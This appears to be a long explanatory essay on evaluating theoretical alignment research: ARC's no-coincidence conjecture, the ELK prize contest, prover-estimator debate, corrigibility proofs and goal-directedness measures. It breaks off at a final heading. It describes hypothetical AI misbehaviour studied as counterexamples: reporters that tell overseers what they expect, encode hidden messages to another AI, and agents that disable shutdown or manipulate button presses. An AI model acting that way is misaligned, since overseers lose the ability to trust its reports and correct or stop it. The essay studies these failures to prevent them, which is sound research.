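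The published failures for the no-coincidence principle are mostly failed statements of the problem, whereas those for ELK are failed solutions. The comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle* describe an early version about counting triangles in graphs, which turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. Another version used ordinary circuits and treated always outputting 1 as the coincidence, but the verifier V could check that by trying a few inputs, and many random circuits output a constant anyway. A third version prevented V from succeeding by sampling but still relied on ordinary random circuits, which don't behave like random functions. This record is good evidence of progress, because someone who only wanted an impressive conjecture could have stopped at the first version.

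### Where the conjecture stands

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture. Neyman reported that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. In its favour, ARC found that the small circuits it examined with the property have very obvious structure, but nobody knows whether larger ones do too.

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023. According to the opening note in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC had not worked on it directly for a while by the time it became public, even though belief in it was at least partly "load-bearing" for belief in the whole agenda.

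Outsiders could work on the computational no-coincidence conjecture because it was stated exactly. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, tried to bring it closer to AI by replacing its random circuits with neural networks. This requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Using an approximation for wide networks, they showed that deep random networks behave this way exactly when the function applied at each artificial neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh qualifies, and ReLU does once it is shifted down by about 0.4. They therefore suggest a version of the conjecture in which the coincidence is that no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, written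 by a reader, shows that with one plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is true, this is evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network. They think a refutation would suggest that inscrutable circuits are common and probably exist inside AI models. ARC agrees that a refutation could matter a lot, and has said it might change its research direction in response. A positive answer is harder to interpret, because some verifier V might work without identifying anything like an explanation. For this reason, Neyman thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for them.

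Neyman also thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics and so can't be proved from them. Yet UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of problems for prospective grantees, includes "Prove the computational no-coincidence conjecture". Neyman thinks a more realistic goal is to find a particular V that probably works. A funder who waited for a proof could easily overlook that success.

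A related conjecture has already been disproved. ARC's current work relies on the principle that analysing a computation can predict its average output at least as well as running it on random samples. ARC had also conjectured that analysis could always do strictly better. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on December 4, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to this stronger conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, and the no-coincidence conjecture is a separate claim.

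### AISI's problem lists

ARC drew its problems from a single research agenda, whereas AISI set out to produce many problems for people who had never worked on alignment. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* (2025) explains that the team takes a proposal for aligning AI and sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system built this way would be safe enough. The team then looks for steps in the argument that nobody can yet support, and tries to restate each gap as a problem in an existing field.

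The team began with debate between AI systems. A developer who relied on it would have to defend four claims: that training has taught the systems to play the game well, that the game rewards correct answers when played well, that the systems will behave similarly once in use, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. The first claim raises questions for learning theory, such as what happens if a system avoids trying its best answers so that training never reinforces them. Gaps in the second claim are suited to complexity theorists, who study what a weak judge can verify with help from a stronger party. The team says that most of the problems don't depend on each other and that a newcomer can understand them without the full safety case.

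One problem on the list, "Provably Correct vs Provably Honest", concerns a form of debate in which one AI, the prover, defends a claim by breaking it into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, judges how likely those are to be true. Existing theorems show that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. These theorems require a lot of computation and a kind of stability, meaning roughly that small errors don't ruin the final answer. UK AISI considers honesty necessary for correctness but not sufficient, and hopes that a formal definition of honesty would make guarantees possible under weaker conditions.

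The reason for wanting this is that nobody will know in advance which questions debate can settle. Where no perfect answer exists, the current theorems guarantee nothing and the debate could output anything. A guarantee of honesty would at least secure the model's real best guess. AISI asks two things:

1. What formal definitions of honesty might be useful? Its first guess is that no small circuit of a certain type should do noticeably better than chance at telling the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones.
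2. How far would such definitions relax the stability and computing requirements, and does any of them give a more efficient form of debate?

One entry in AISI's research agenda recommends three papers to read. A complexity theorist could start on it right away but might not know when they had finished, because its first question has no test for success beyond usefulness. Other entries are more precise. For example, AISI suspects that a certain algorithm in the debate theorems must take exponential time, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. The team admitted in 2025 that many of the problems in its agenda were not yet concrete enough to work on.

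UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. The projects it funded are in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Institutions submitted fewer than two applications each on average, so interest extended well beyond a few alignment groups. This is a success for a programme meant to recruit specialists from outside alignment.

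A large number of applicants is weak evidence that AISI chose the right problems, because large grants would attract many applicants even to a badly chosen list. Applicants could also propose work that was not on the list. For instance, one featured project tests a training method that one of the project's leaders had helped develop.

Some alignment researchers doubt that debate is the right place to start. Christiano and colleagues considered it in their work on ELK and concluded that it would not solve ELK even if debate's other difficulties went away. If so, specialists could fill many of the gaps in the debate argument and still have a model that tells people what they would have believed anyway. But a commenter who didn't expect debate to work thought AISI's exercise had still turned up problems that would be useful elsewhere.

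### What a precise version can leave out

The main worry about crisp problems is that researchers make them crisp by removing the hard part. The no-coincidence conjecture is a good example. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, described the agenda in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he puts at less than 50-50. The conjecture covers only a form of the first bet. It requires that suitable advice exists and that V can check it, but not that anyone can find it, so a proof would leave the second, riskier bet unresolved.

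Favouring precise problems can also draw effort away from problems that are hard to make precise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists the parts of ARC's agenda. Work on predicting the average behaviour of random networks has advanced quickly, and ARC can give pieces of it to academics. Detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons would, if it worked, solve the problem of deception, but nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now. Another step, identifying structure and using it in predictions, relies on the no-coincidence idea, and ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of this step.

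Some notions may be too broad to formalise before applying them. A commenter on AISI's agenda gave "systematic human error" as an example, asking what error would not count as systematic in a detailed enough model. The team replied with a narrower assumption, that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. It proposed changing debate to report uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could change the answer, but acknowledged that it was still making a big assumption about people.

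A good problem statement therefore includes both the informal question and the formal one, and specifies which takes precedence if they conflict. Neyman did this by writing that ARC was not committed to its formulation and would want to revise it if a clever trick made it trivial. It also helps to ask a specialist, before funding the work, for the easiest solution that technically satisfies the formal problem. If that solution would be useless, the statement needs more work. The gap between the formal problem and real systems can become a research problem in its own right, as it did for Dunbar and Aaronson, although they studied random networks rather than the trained ones that matter.

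The author can also include cases that any answer must get right. For AISI's question about honesty, an obvious case is ELK's human simulator, a reporter that answers correctly throughout training but then answers that the diamond is there when the predictor has computed that it isn't. A definition that counted this reporter as honest would not answer the original question.

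## What is a counterexample to an alignment proposal worth?

In mathematics, one counterexample refutes a general claim, but proposals for aligning AI are rarely exact enough to be refuted that way. A critic can usually imagine some way for a proposal to fail, and its supporters can usually change a detail and carry on. A funder who receives a counterexample therefore has to work out whether it gives anyone a reason to change their plans.

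### The builder and the breaker

Paul Christiano built a research method around counterexamples. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between proposing a plausible algorithm for aligning AI and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He is most concerned about failures in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to replace the algorithm or try to improve it.

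Christiano and colleagues describe the method as a game. A builder proposes a way of training a model, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the training might fail. The builder explains what the model ought to learn in that world, and the breaker describes something worse that it could learn instead. The builder may object that the breaker's world makes no sense. The breaker has to find another case if the objection holds, and otherwise the builder has to find another proposal. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has used the same game to clarify concepts.

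Christiano would count it as a success to find either a proposal that nobody can break or a hard case that defeats every proposal and helps explain why alignment might be impossible. Researchers would then test the unbroken proposal in practice. In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding such a proposal.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) shows how a round of proposal and counterexample works. The first proposal was to train a reporter, which answers questions about what a model knows, on questions that people can answer with confidence. The counterexample was the human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a person would answer instead of reporting what the model knows. It would do just as well on the training questions, so the training could produce it instead of an honest reporter.

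The builder repairs the proposal by having someone better informed label the data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer now makes mistakes in training that a truthful reporter would avoid.

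The breaker responds with a better simulator that checks for all hundred weaknesses. It goes wrong only when the predictor itself has missed the tampering, and the truthful reporter goes wrong in those cases too, so training does not favor the truthful reporter. When the AI later finds an attack that relies on physics no human knows, perhaps a way to corrupt the computer's memory through a quirk of its transistors, the better simulator still answers that the diamond is there.

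The second break is more informative than the first, which a builder could blame on an inattentive observer. The builder now knows that human labels can contain only what humans can understand, so the next repair has to extend human understanding. Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants do science and explain the results to people, assuming for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. The breaker replies that a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way, so for any given amount of compute, the AI may know things that its assisted overseers don't.

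Another repair was to search directly for the picture of the world that would best help people predict the footage. But that picture might not contain anything people would recognise as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough in the worst case, and turned to regularisers, extra terms in training that favour some models over others that answer the training questions equally well.

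### What ARC paid for

In January and February 2022, ARC invited outsiders to play the builder and propose training strategies for ELK. Entrants could win prizes without solving the problem. ARC offered $5,000 for any strategy that handled all the counterexamples ARC had already described, so that breaking it would require a new counterexample. It reserved $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered, provided that the strategy seemed promising enough or that breaking it required a new idea. ARC also offered intermediate prizes for other contributions, including new counterexamples.

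In the first round, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in awards for proposals from eight people, but lists only seven distinct names. Sam Marks won the most, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky, who had been Open Philanthropy's executive director during the MIRI review, would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. He had never written machine learning code and estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest.

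ARC received 197 proposals in total. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, or $274,000 altogether. The average prize was about $7,800. Nobody won $50,000 or solved ELK, and ARC published a counterexample to every family of proposals that won a prize.

Whether a proposal won a prize or an honourable mention depended on how much the breaker had to assume to defeat it. Some entrants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, while a truthful reporter's answers also depend on what happened off camera, so they proposed rewarding reporters for varied answers. But a reporter can also vary its answers by picking at random among the possibilities that fit the footage, and ARC had already listed that strategy. The best of these proposals received $1,000.

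Other entrants rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers are much less useful for that. A dishonest reporter could still encode information for the second AI in the wording of its answers. ARC thought this would almost always be possible, so it again paid $1,000.

Prizes went to proposals that made the code harder to use, for instance by allowing only a few answers and requiring the answers to different questions to be consistent. To break these proposals, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could encode its message in details that nothing else depends on, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world.

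Most submissions to the ELK contest explored approaches ARC had also considered, though several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. The overlap is some evidence that ARC's list of counterexamples covered the obvious ideas, but it doesn't independently confirm that the counterexamples are good, because ARC also judged the contest. ARC admitted that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and warned that a proposal without a prize might still be valuable.

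ARC had said that a major purpose of the contest was to support people while they learned enough to contribute. LTFF used the results for a similar purpose, paying for an event where the winners could meet each other and professional researchers. (The fund gives two figures for the grant, $54,543 and $72,000.) Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *April 2023*, the fund's report on 16 months of grants, that the contest had presumably selected people who were unusually likely to be able to help with alignment. LTFF treated a prize as evidence about the person who won it, even though ARC had broken the proposal.

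### How one counterexample changed the rules of debate

In research on debate, which has a longer record, a counterexample led other researchers to change the method. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle very complex questions by watching two AIs debate. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to challenge, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

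In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise without that assumption. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so hard that the honest debater cannot find the false one, even if both know that it exists. For example, a computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater could insist that the number is prime and divide the claim into a thousand smaller ones, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which could take impractically long.

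This counterexample is strong because the honest side was supposed to win by pointing to the flaw, and here it can't. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem had also come up naturally in experiments, so nobody could dismiss it as purely theoretical.

The first repair, doubly-efficient debate, does not break claims into smaller ones as the debate goes along. An honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check. For a large piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part works. The method assumes that such an argument exists and is short enough to write, so it covers fewer problems than the original theorem.

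Prover-estimator debate brings back the smaller claims and changes who has to find a mistake. The estimator gives each of the prover's smaller claims a probability, and the prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins, so confusing the opponent no longer helps.

Roughly put, the estimator in the 600-digit number example could give each of the thousand claims a 99% chance of being true. No single probability is wrong enough for the prover to challenge. But the argument works only if all thousand claims are true. If they are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 23,000, so the dishonest prover loses.

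An honest prover would also lose with this argument, even if the number were prime. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover to have a stable argument, one that tiny changes in these probabilities would not overturn. An honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable parts can always win. The guarantee against dishonest provers does not need stability, because an honest estimator wins on average with computing power comparable to the prover's. So when stability fails, the method rejects some true claims instead of accepting false ones.

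An early version of the repair's main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by the probability of each smaller claim conditional on other claims. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses each smaller claim's overall probability instead.

Some true claims may have no stable argument that a prover could find efficiently, and nobody knows how common such claims are among the questions that matter. AISI notes in its list of problems for The Alignment Project that most real computations include at least one step where a mistake would ruin the result. The theorems assume those steps are known to everyone, including the estimator, an assumption AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. A stable argument may also rest on several independent pieces of evidence, and an AI could supply many pieces that look independent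 but come from one source. Even if all these problems were solved, honest debaters could still disclose information they shouldn't, a concern raised in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

Prover-estimator debate came five years after Barnes's counterexample, a gap much longer than the usual project grant. A funder in 2020 would have had to judge the criticism before the repair existed, but could have seen that the problem affected the main mechanism of debate and had appeared in experiments.

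### Telling a good counterexample from a cheap one

Some counterexamples take very little effort to produce. ARC told contestants that a breaker can suppose the model does whatever scores best in training, then look for a case where that is bad. A critic can use this strategy against almost any proposal. A funder learns little from seeing it used again, because someone with no special insight could have written the same criticism.

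When judging a counterexample, it helps to ask whether the proposal's main idea survives the most obvious repair. In some ELK proposals, the reporter can send messages through its choice of wording, but limiting it to "yes" and "no" removes most of this problem and keeps the main idea. There was no such patch for obfuscated arguments, a counterexample to debate. One repair gave up debate's recursive structure, and the other changed each debater's job.

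A counterexample is worth more if it covers a whole class of proposals. The human simulator began as a story about a single vault. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a theorem about training in general. The paper uses diagrams that show which facts influence which others and what the AI and its developers can each observe. Because developers can base their feedback only on what they observe, an honest agent and an agent that predicts the developers' verdicts can earn the same rewards in training, even if every verdict is correct. So no training strategy that depends only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

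This theorem would have saved some contestants a lot of time in 2022, when ARC only suspected that a solution would have to look inside the model. But the theorem only concerns whether an honest agent can be guaranteed, so training could still usually produce one. It also doesn't rule out strategies that use the model's internal workings.

A counterexample to a whole class of proposals can stay useful for years. Some contestants wanted to train a model to imitate a series of increasingly careful human judges, hoping it would generalise to telling the truth. ARC answered that the model might instead learn to imitate a judge slightly more careful than any in the training data, who could still miss some tampering. Numbering the judges and asking for a very high number would not help, because the model would have no reason to interpret that as a request for the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned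 Training* (2026) proposes something similar for language models, which is to train the model under many levels of oversight and then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This may work well on current models, but anyone who offers it as a solution to ELK in the worst case still has to answer ARC's objection.

Plausibility is harder to judge. When the researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is compelling enough to act on, Christiano replied that he considers a story plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He does check his own stories. In one, an AI predicted everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms, which he then realised was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. A version with a less detailed simulation survived, and he went back to improving the algorithm. ARC likewise admitted that,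 for one of its counterexamples in the contest, it was unclear whether any real computer could do what the dishonest model had to do.

The best counterexamples also show the builder what to do next. The builder can't use an objection like "A clever enough AI would get around this" to improve the proposal. The better simulator in the ELK game showed that the training data lacked cases no human could have understood. Barnes's problem implied that an honest debater must be able to win without finding the flaw, and prover-estimator debate has that property.

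### Does the worst case rule out too much?

Many people think Christiano has set himself an impossible task, since any method will surely fail under some conditions. The models in his stories, which simulate physics or deduce everything from a list of axioms, also look nothing like real neural networks. A researcher who abandons a method at the first story in which it fails could lose one that would have worked on every AI anyone builds.

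Christiano expects even messy networks, if they are capable, to do some things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling. He had seen no alignment proposal that relied on messiness to work. Christiano and colleagues also worry that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, when there is too little time to develop another.

These are good reasons to keep looking for something better than a method that breaks in theory, but not to leave that method unused, and Christiano doesn't treat them that way. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on in parallel. He and his coauthors thought that even some of the simplest approaches to ELK would probably play a part in a practical attempt at alignment.

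LTFF has funded a method that one of its managers expected to fail in the worst case. In March 2023 it approved $167,480 for four researchers to extend a technique that looks inside a language model for a direction representing whether a statement is true. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, thought that even a good outcome would solve ELK only in the average case, because the detector would fail once developers trained a model against it. He still supported the grant because he thought better detection of deception could help persuade people to stop before they built something too capable.

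### Grants for criticism

LTFF also paid for criticism directly, in small amounts. Bergal and colleagues list a $25,000 grant to Jack Ryan in April 2022 for "alignment theory agenda evaluation". In July 2022 the fund gave Quinn Dougherty $9,000 for a workshop to refine and criticise a new research programme and assess how hazardous it was. An anonymous researcher got $7,645 that November to study the assumptions behind most existing work on alignment and AI forecasting. In January 2023 Sam Marks, the contest's biggest first-round winner, got $26,000 for three people to spend three weeks reviewing alignment agendas.

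These four grants total about $68,000, a little over half a percent of the $12.16 million the fund paid out in the period. LTFF published only a one-line description of each and did not say whether the criticism changed anyone's plans.

A funder might want to buy more criticism but should be careful about whom it pays, as a simple calculation with invented numbers suggests. Suppose a funder is about to spend $1 million on an agenda and first pays a critic $25,000. If the critic has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would have made the grant worthless, the expected saving is $100,000. But if the critic also has a 5% chance of talking the funder out of a good grant, at a net loss of $2 million, the expected loss is also $100,000. The two cancel out, and the funder is worse off on average by the critic's $25,000 fee.

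Funders can also ask for counterexamples as part of a larger programme. The Alignment Project invited applicants to find problems on which a weak verifier questioning a powerful AI provably cannot guarantee safety. It specified that these should correspond to problems people want the AI to solve, which excludes many of the stranger cases an applicant could invent.

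## How can a new formal definition be judged?

Counterexamples can defeat definitions as well as proposals. Suppose someone defines an honest AI as one that never says anything false. An AI that makes an innocent mistake would then be dishonest, and an AI that never says anything would be honest. Anyone can find those two problems in a minute. Most formal definitions go wrong in less obvious ways, and five tests help to find out how:

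- Clear cases. Does the definition give the right answer where everyone already agrees on it?
- Trivial cases. Does it exclude things that qualify by accident or by doing nothing, like the silent AI?
- Small changes. Does the answer stay the same if someone rewords the definition slightly, or describes the same system in another way?
- Measurement. Can anyone calculate the answer for some system, even a toy one? Definitions in the theory of natural abstractions, which concerns the concepts that different learners share, must eventually pass this test on trained networks.
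- New results. Does the definition let people prove or correct something that they couldn't with the informal idea?

The last test deserves the most weight. A careful researcher who was making no progress could pass the other four by adjusting the wording until no awkward cases remained, but would find it harder to produce a result that surprised people who already had the informal idea.

### Corrigibility and the off-button

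An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, for instance by changing its goals or shutting it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term in *Corrigibility*. Informally, they wanted an AI that tolerates or helps with correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, and keeps the programmers able to correct any new systems it builds. To have something they could prove theorems about, they studied a much smaller case, an agent with an off-button, and set five requirements for its goals:

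1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds new systems, including successors to itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A machine that does nothing would more or less meet the first four requirements, and the fifth excludes it.

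To see the difficulty, suppose an agent gets 10 if nobody presses its button and 4 if someone does. It gains 6 by blocking the button. Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's coauthors, removes this incentive by adding a compensating payment to the agent's score whenever someone presses the button:

payment = expected score if nobody presses − expected score for shutting down if someone does

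Here the payment is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent gets 10 either way. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then nothing it does can change the payment.

The trouble is that the payment depends on what the agent does beforehand. Suppose the agent is about to build some heavy machinery, and can save a little effort by leaving out the part that makes the machinery obey the button. With invented numbers:

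| What the agent builds | Score if nobody presses | Score if someone presses | Payment | Total if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery that obeys the button | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Machinery that ignores the button | 10.1 | −100 | 110.1 | 10.1 |

Under utility indifference, the agent's compensation grows to cover the damage, so the agent prefers machinery that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens no matter how small the saving or how great the damage. The agent will give up nothing to keep its shutdown button working, so utility indifference completely fails the requirement about new systems.

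The requirements about pressing the button fail less obviously. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this payment won't sacrifice any of its normal goal, however little, to change the chance that someone presses the button. But the agent can still have a reason to interfere. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the payment on tails rises to 10 and the agent expects 10 overall. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. If somebody had already built an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it.

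The paper's formal proxy for manipulation was an agent giving something up to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues had warned that some manipulation would take other forms, and the coin case is an example. If the proxy had been the only test, someone could have proved the theorem and announced that the problem was solved. Readers could see that it wasn't because the requirements had also been written down.

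Writing the requirements down also uncovered a conflict between two of them. Until someone presses the button, the payment makes the agent act exactly like one that cares only about its normal goal, and such an agent would never use any resources to stay easy to shut down. A corrigible agent should use some, but without a limit it might waste valuable resources checking again and again that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues left open how much it should use, a question nobody would have needed to ask if corrigibility had remained an informal idea.

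Researchers still use the five requirements as a checklist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts any goal into a corrigible one. It meets four of the requirements directly and needs an extension to meet the one about new systems. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut itself off or tamper with its reward, and the reward wrongly favours some catastrophes. Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate goals in strict order of priority, starting with deference to the human and ending with the task.

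The top priority directly rewards the agent for waiting for the human's decision, so it is unsurprising that the agent waits. The more informative results concern how large the gaps between priorities must be, and how often the agent might fail if it learns each goal imperfectly. Nayebi's definition of truthfulness handles some clear cases poorly. It requires only that every statement the agent makes is true, so an agent could satisfy it and still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them.

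### What counts as an agent?

Corrigibility was defined by a list of requirements that nothing was known to meet, but other definitions are meant to classify existing systems. For example, many worries about AI concern systems that pursue goals, so it would help to recognise such systems. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently.

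Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. Now move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn about the change. If the mouse starts heading left, its movement is a decision. In symbols, the test is whether

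P(mouse's rule | do(cheese usually right)) ≠ P(mouse's rule | do(cheese usually left))

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the condition and holds everything else fixed. The response must also disappear when the mouse's movements no longer affect anything, which shows that the mouse was adapting for the sake of the consequences. To find out what the mouse ultimately wants, the experimenter checks which variables it still responds to once they have no further effects. The mouse would stop caring about the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

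This definition does well at excluding things that only happen to suit a purpose. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Likewise, the process of training an AI by reward is an agent, but the trained system usually isn't once its learning has stopped.

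People who worry about what trained systems will do may think this gets the most important case wrong, but Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness comes from the process that made it.

The definition also corrected a mistake. In 2021 Tom Everitt and coauthors had suggested rewarding a content-recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for real clicks. They concluded from their diagram that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who included Everitt, showed that this depends on where the model of the user comes from. If developers train it on past clicks, people's reactions to recommendations affect the predicted clicks, and the system adapts to those reactions. The old diagram did not distinguish this case from one in which the predicted clicks are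 unaffected by those reactions. This is strong evidence of progress, because the definition changed a conclusion about safety that one of its creators had published.

Kenton and colleagues reported cases that their method gets wrong. It treats a human and a robot as one agent if they share a goal. It can miss an agent that affects its own score only through another agent's reaction. Its answers also depend on which variables the modeller includes.

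Two years later, two members of the same team and two other researchers reported a worse problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The method needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", such as the mouse's rule or the chance of slipping, but doesn't define what a mechanism is. The paper described essentially the same mouse with and without those labels, and the method found an agent only in the version with labels, so it clearly fails the test about small changes.

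### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a score. A system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that "it is trying to get this" predicts its behaviour better than chance does:

score = average log-probability of its actions under the best goal-based prediction − average log-probability under random choice

The goal-based predictions assume that the system pursues the goal with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is based on the level of competence that gives the best predictions.

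If a mouse choosing between left and right goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction also gives the cheese side a probability of 80%. Its average log-probability is −0.50. Predicting a random choice gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues proved several properties that the informal idea suggests. Random behaviour scores zero, nothing scores above zero for a goal it can't affect, and doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score. They also proved the less obvious result that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. An observer can therefore see signs of a long-term plan before it finishes.

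In a small simulated world, the score fell towards zero as the researchers made more of the system's moves random. It also fell, from 37.8 to 16.8, when they enlarged the goal from one square to three. The system acted optimally both times, but a larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to.

The score gives some odd results. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for cheese, though changing the sign for worse-than-random behaviour would fix that. The rock in the pipe is a harder problem. If a modeller treats its size as a choice among eight, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score of ln 8, about 2.1. The causal definition excluded the rock based on what would happen if the pipe were different, but this score depends only on what the system actually does. MacDermott and colleagues suggested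 that combining the two approaches might help, but left that for future work.

The choice of variables matters here too. Given a wide enough range of possible goals, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for "wanting" to perform its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. The calculation may also be impractical for large systems.

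*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) offers stranger cases as counterexamples to the score. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as pursuit. This counterexample is weak because the formula sensibly gives zero when every way of acting leads to the same result.

Rajcic and Søgaard's better objection is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals may predict its behaviour equally well until someone changes the experiment, and there is no obvious limit to the number of such distinctions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

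Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more generally that whether something is an agent always depends on prior choices, such as where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which goals count as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have that as its goal. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. If they are right, the definitions are still usable, just as speed is a usable concept even though it is always measured relative to something. But anyone who reports that a system is or isn't goal-directed should state the choices behind the result and check whether other reasonable choices would change it.

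A successor from 2025 deals with a different problem. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might be half-hearted, or it might have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

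For example, they asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. Suppose random choice gives a tower of 15 cm, a model's measuring skills would allow 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. To estimate those skills, the researchers gave each model the measuring task by itself. In spring 2025, they tested eight models, all now long out of date, and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Models often took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

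Everitt and colleagues made the concept measurable in real language models, but also changed it. Their score measures how hard a model tries at a task the experimenter assigns, and that task must be divisible into separate skills. Much of the original worry was about goals that nobody assigned.

Goal-directedness is also still confused with ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a measure of how often a model's moves through a grid match the best possible ones. Matches became rarer as the grids got larger and had more obstacles, but this could happen even if the model was trying just as hard.

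### When definitions multiply

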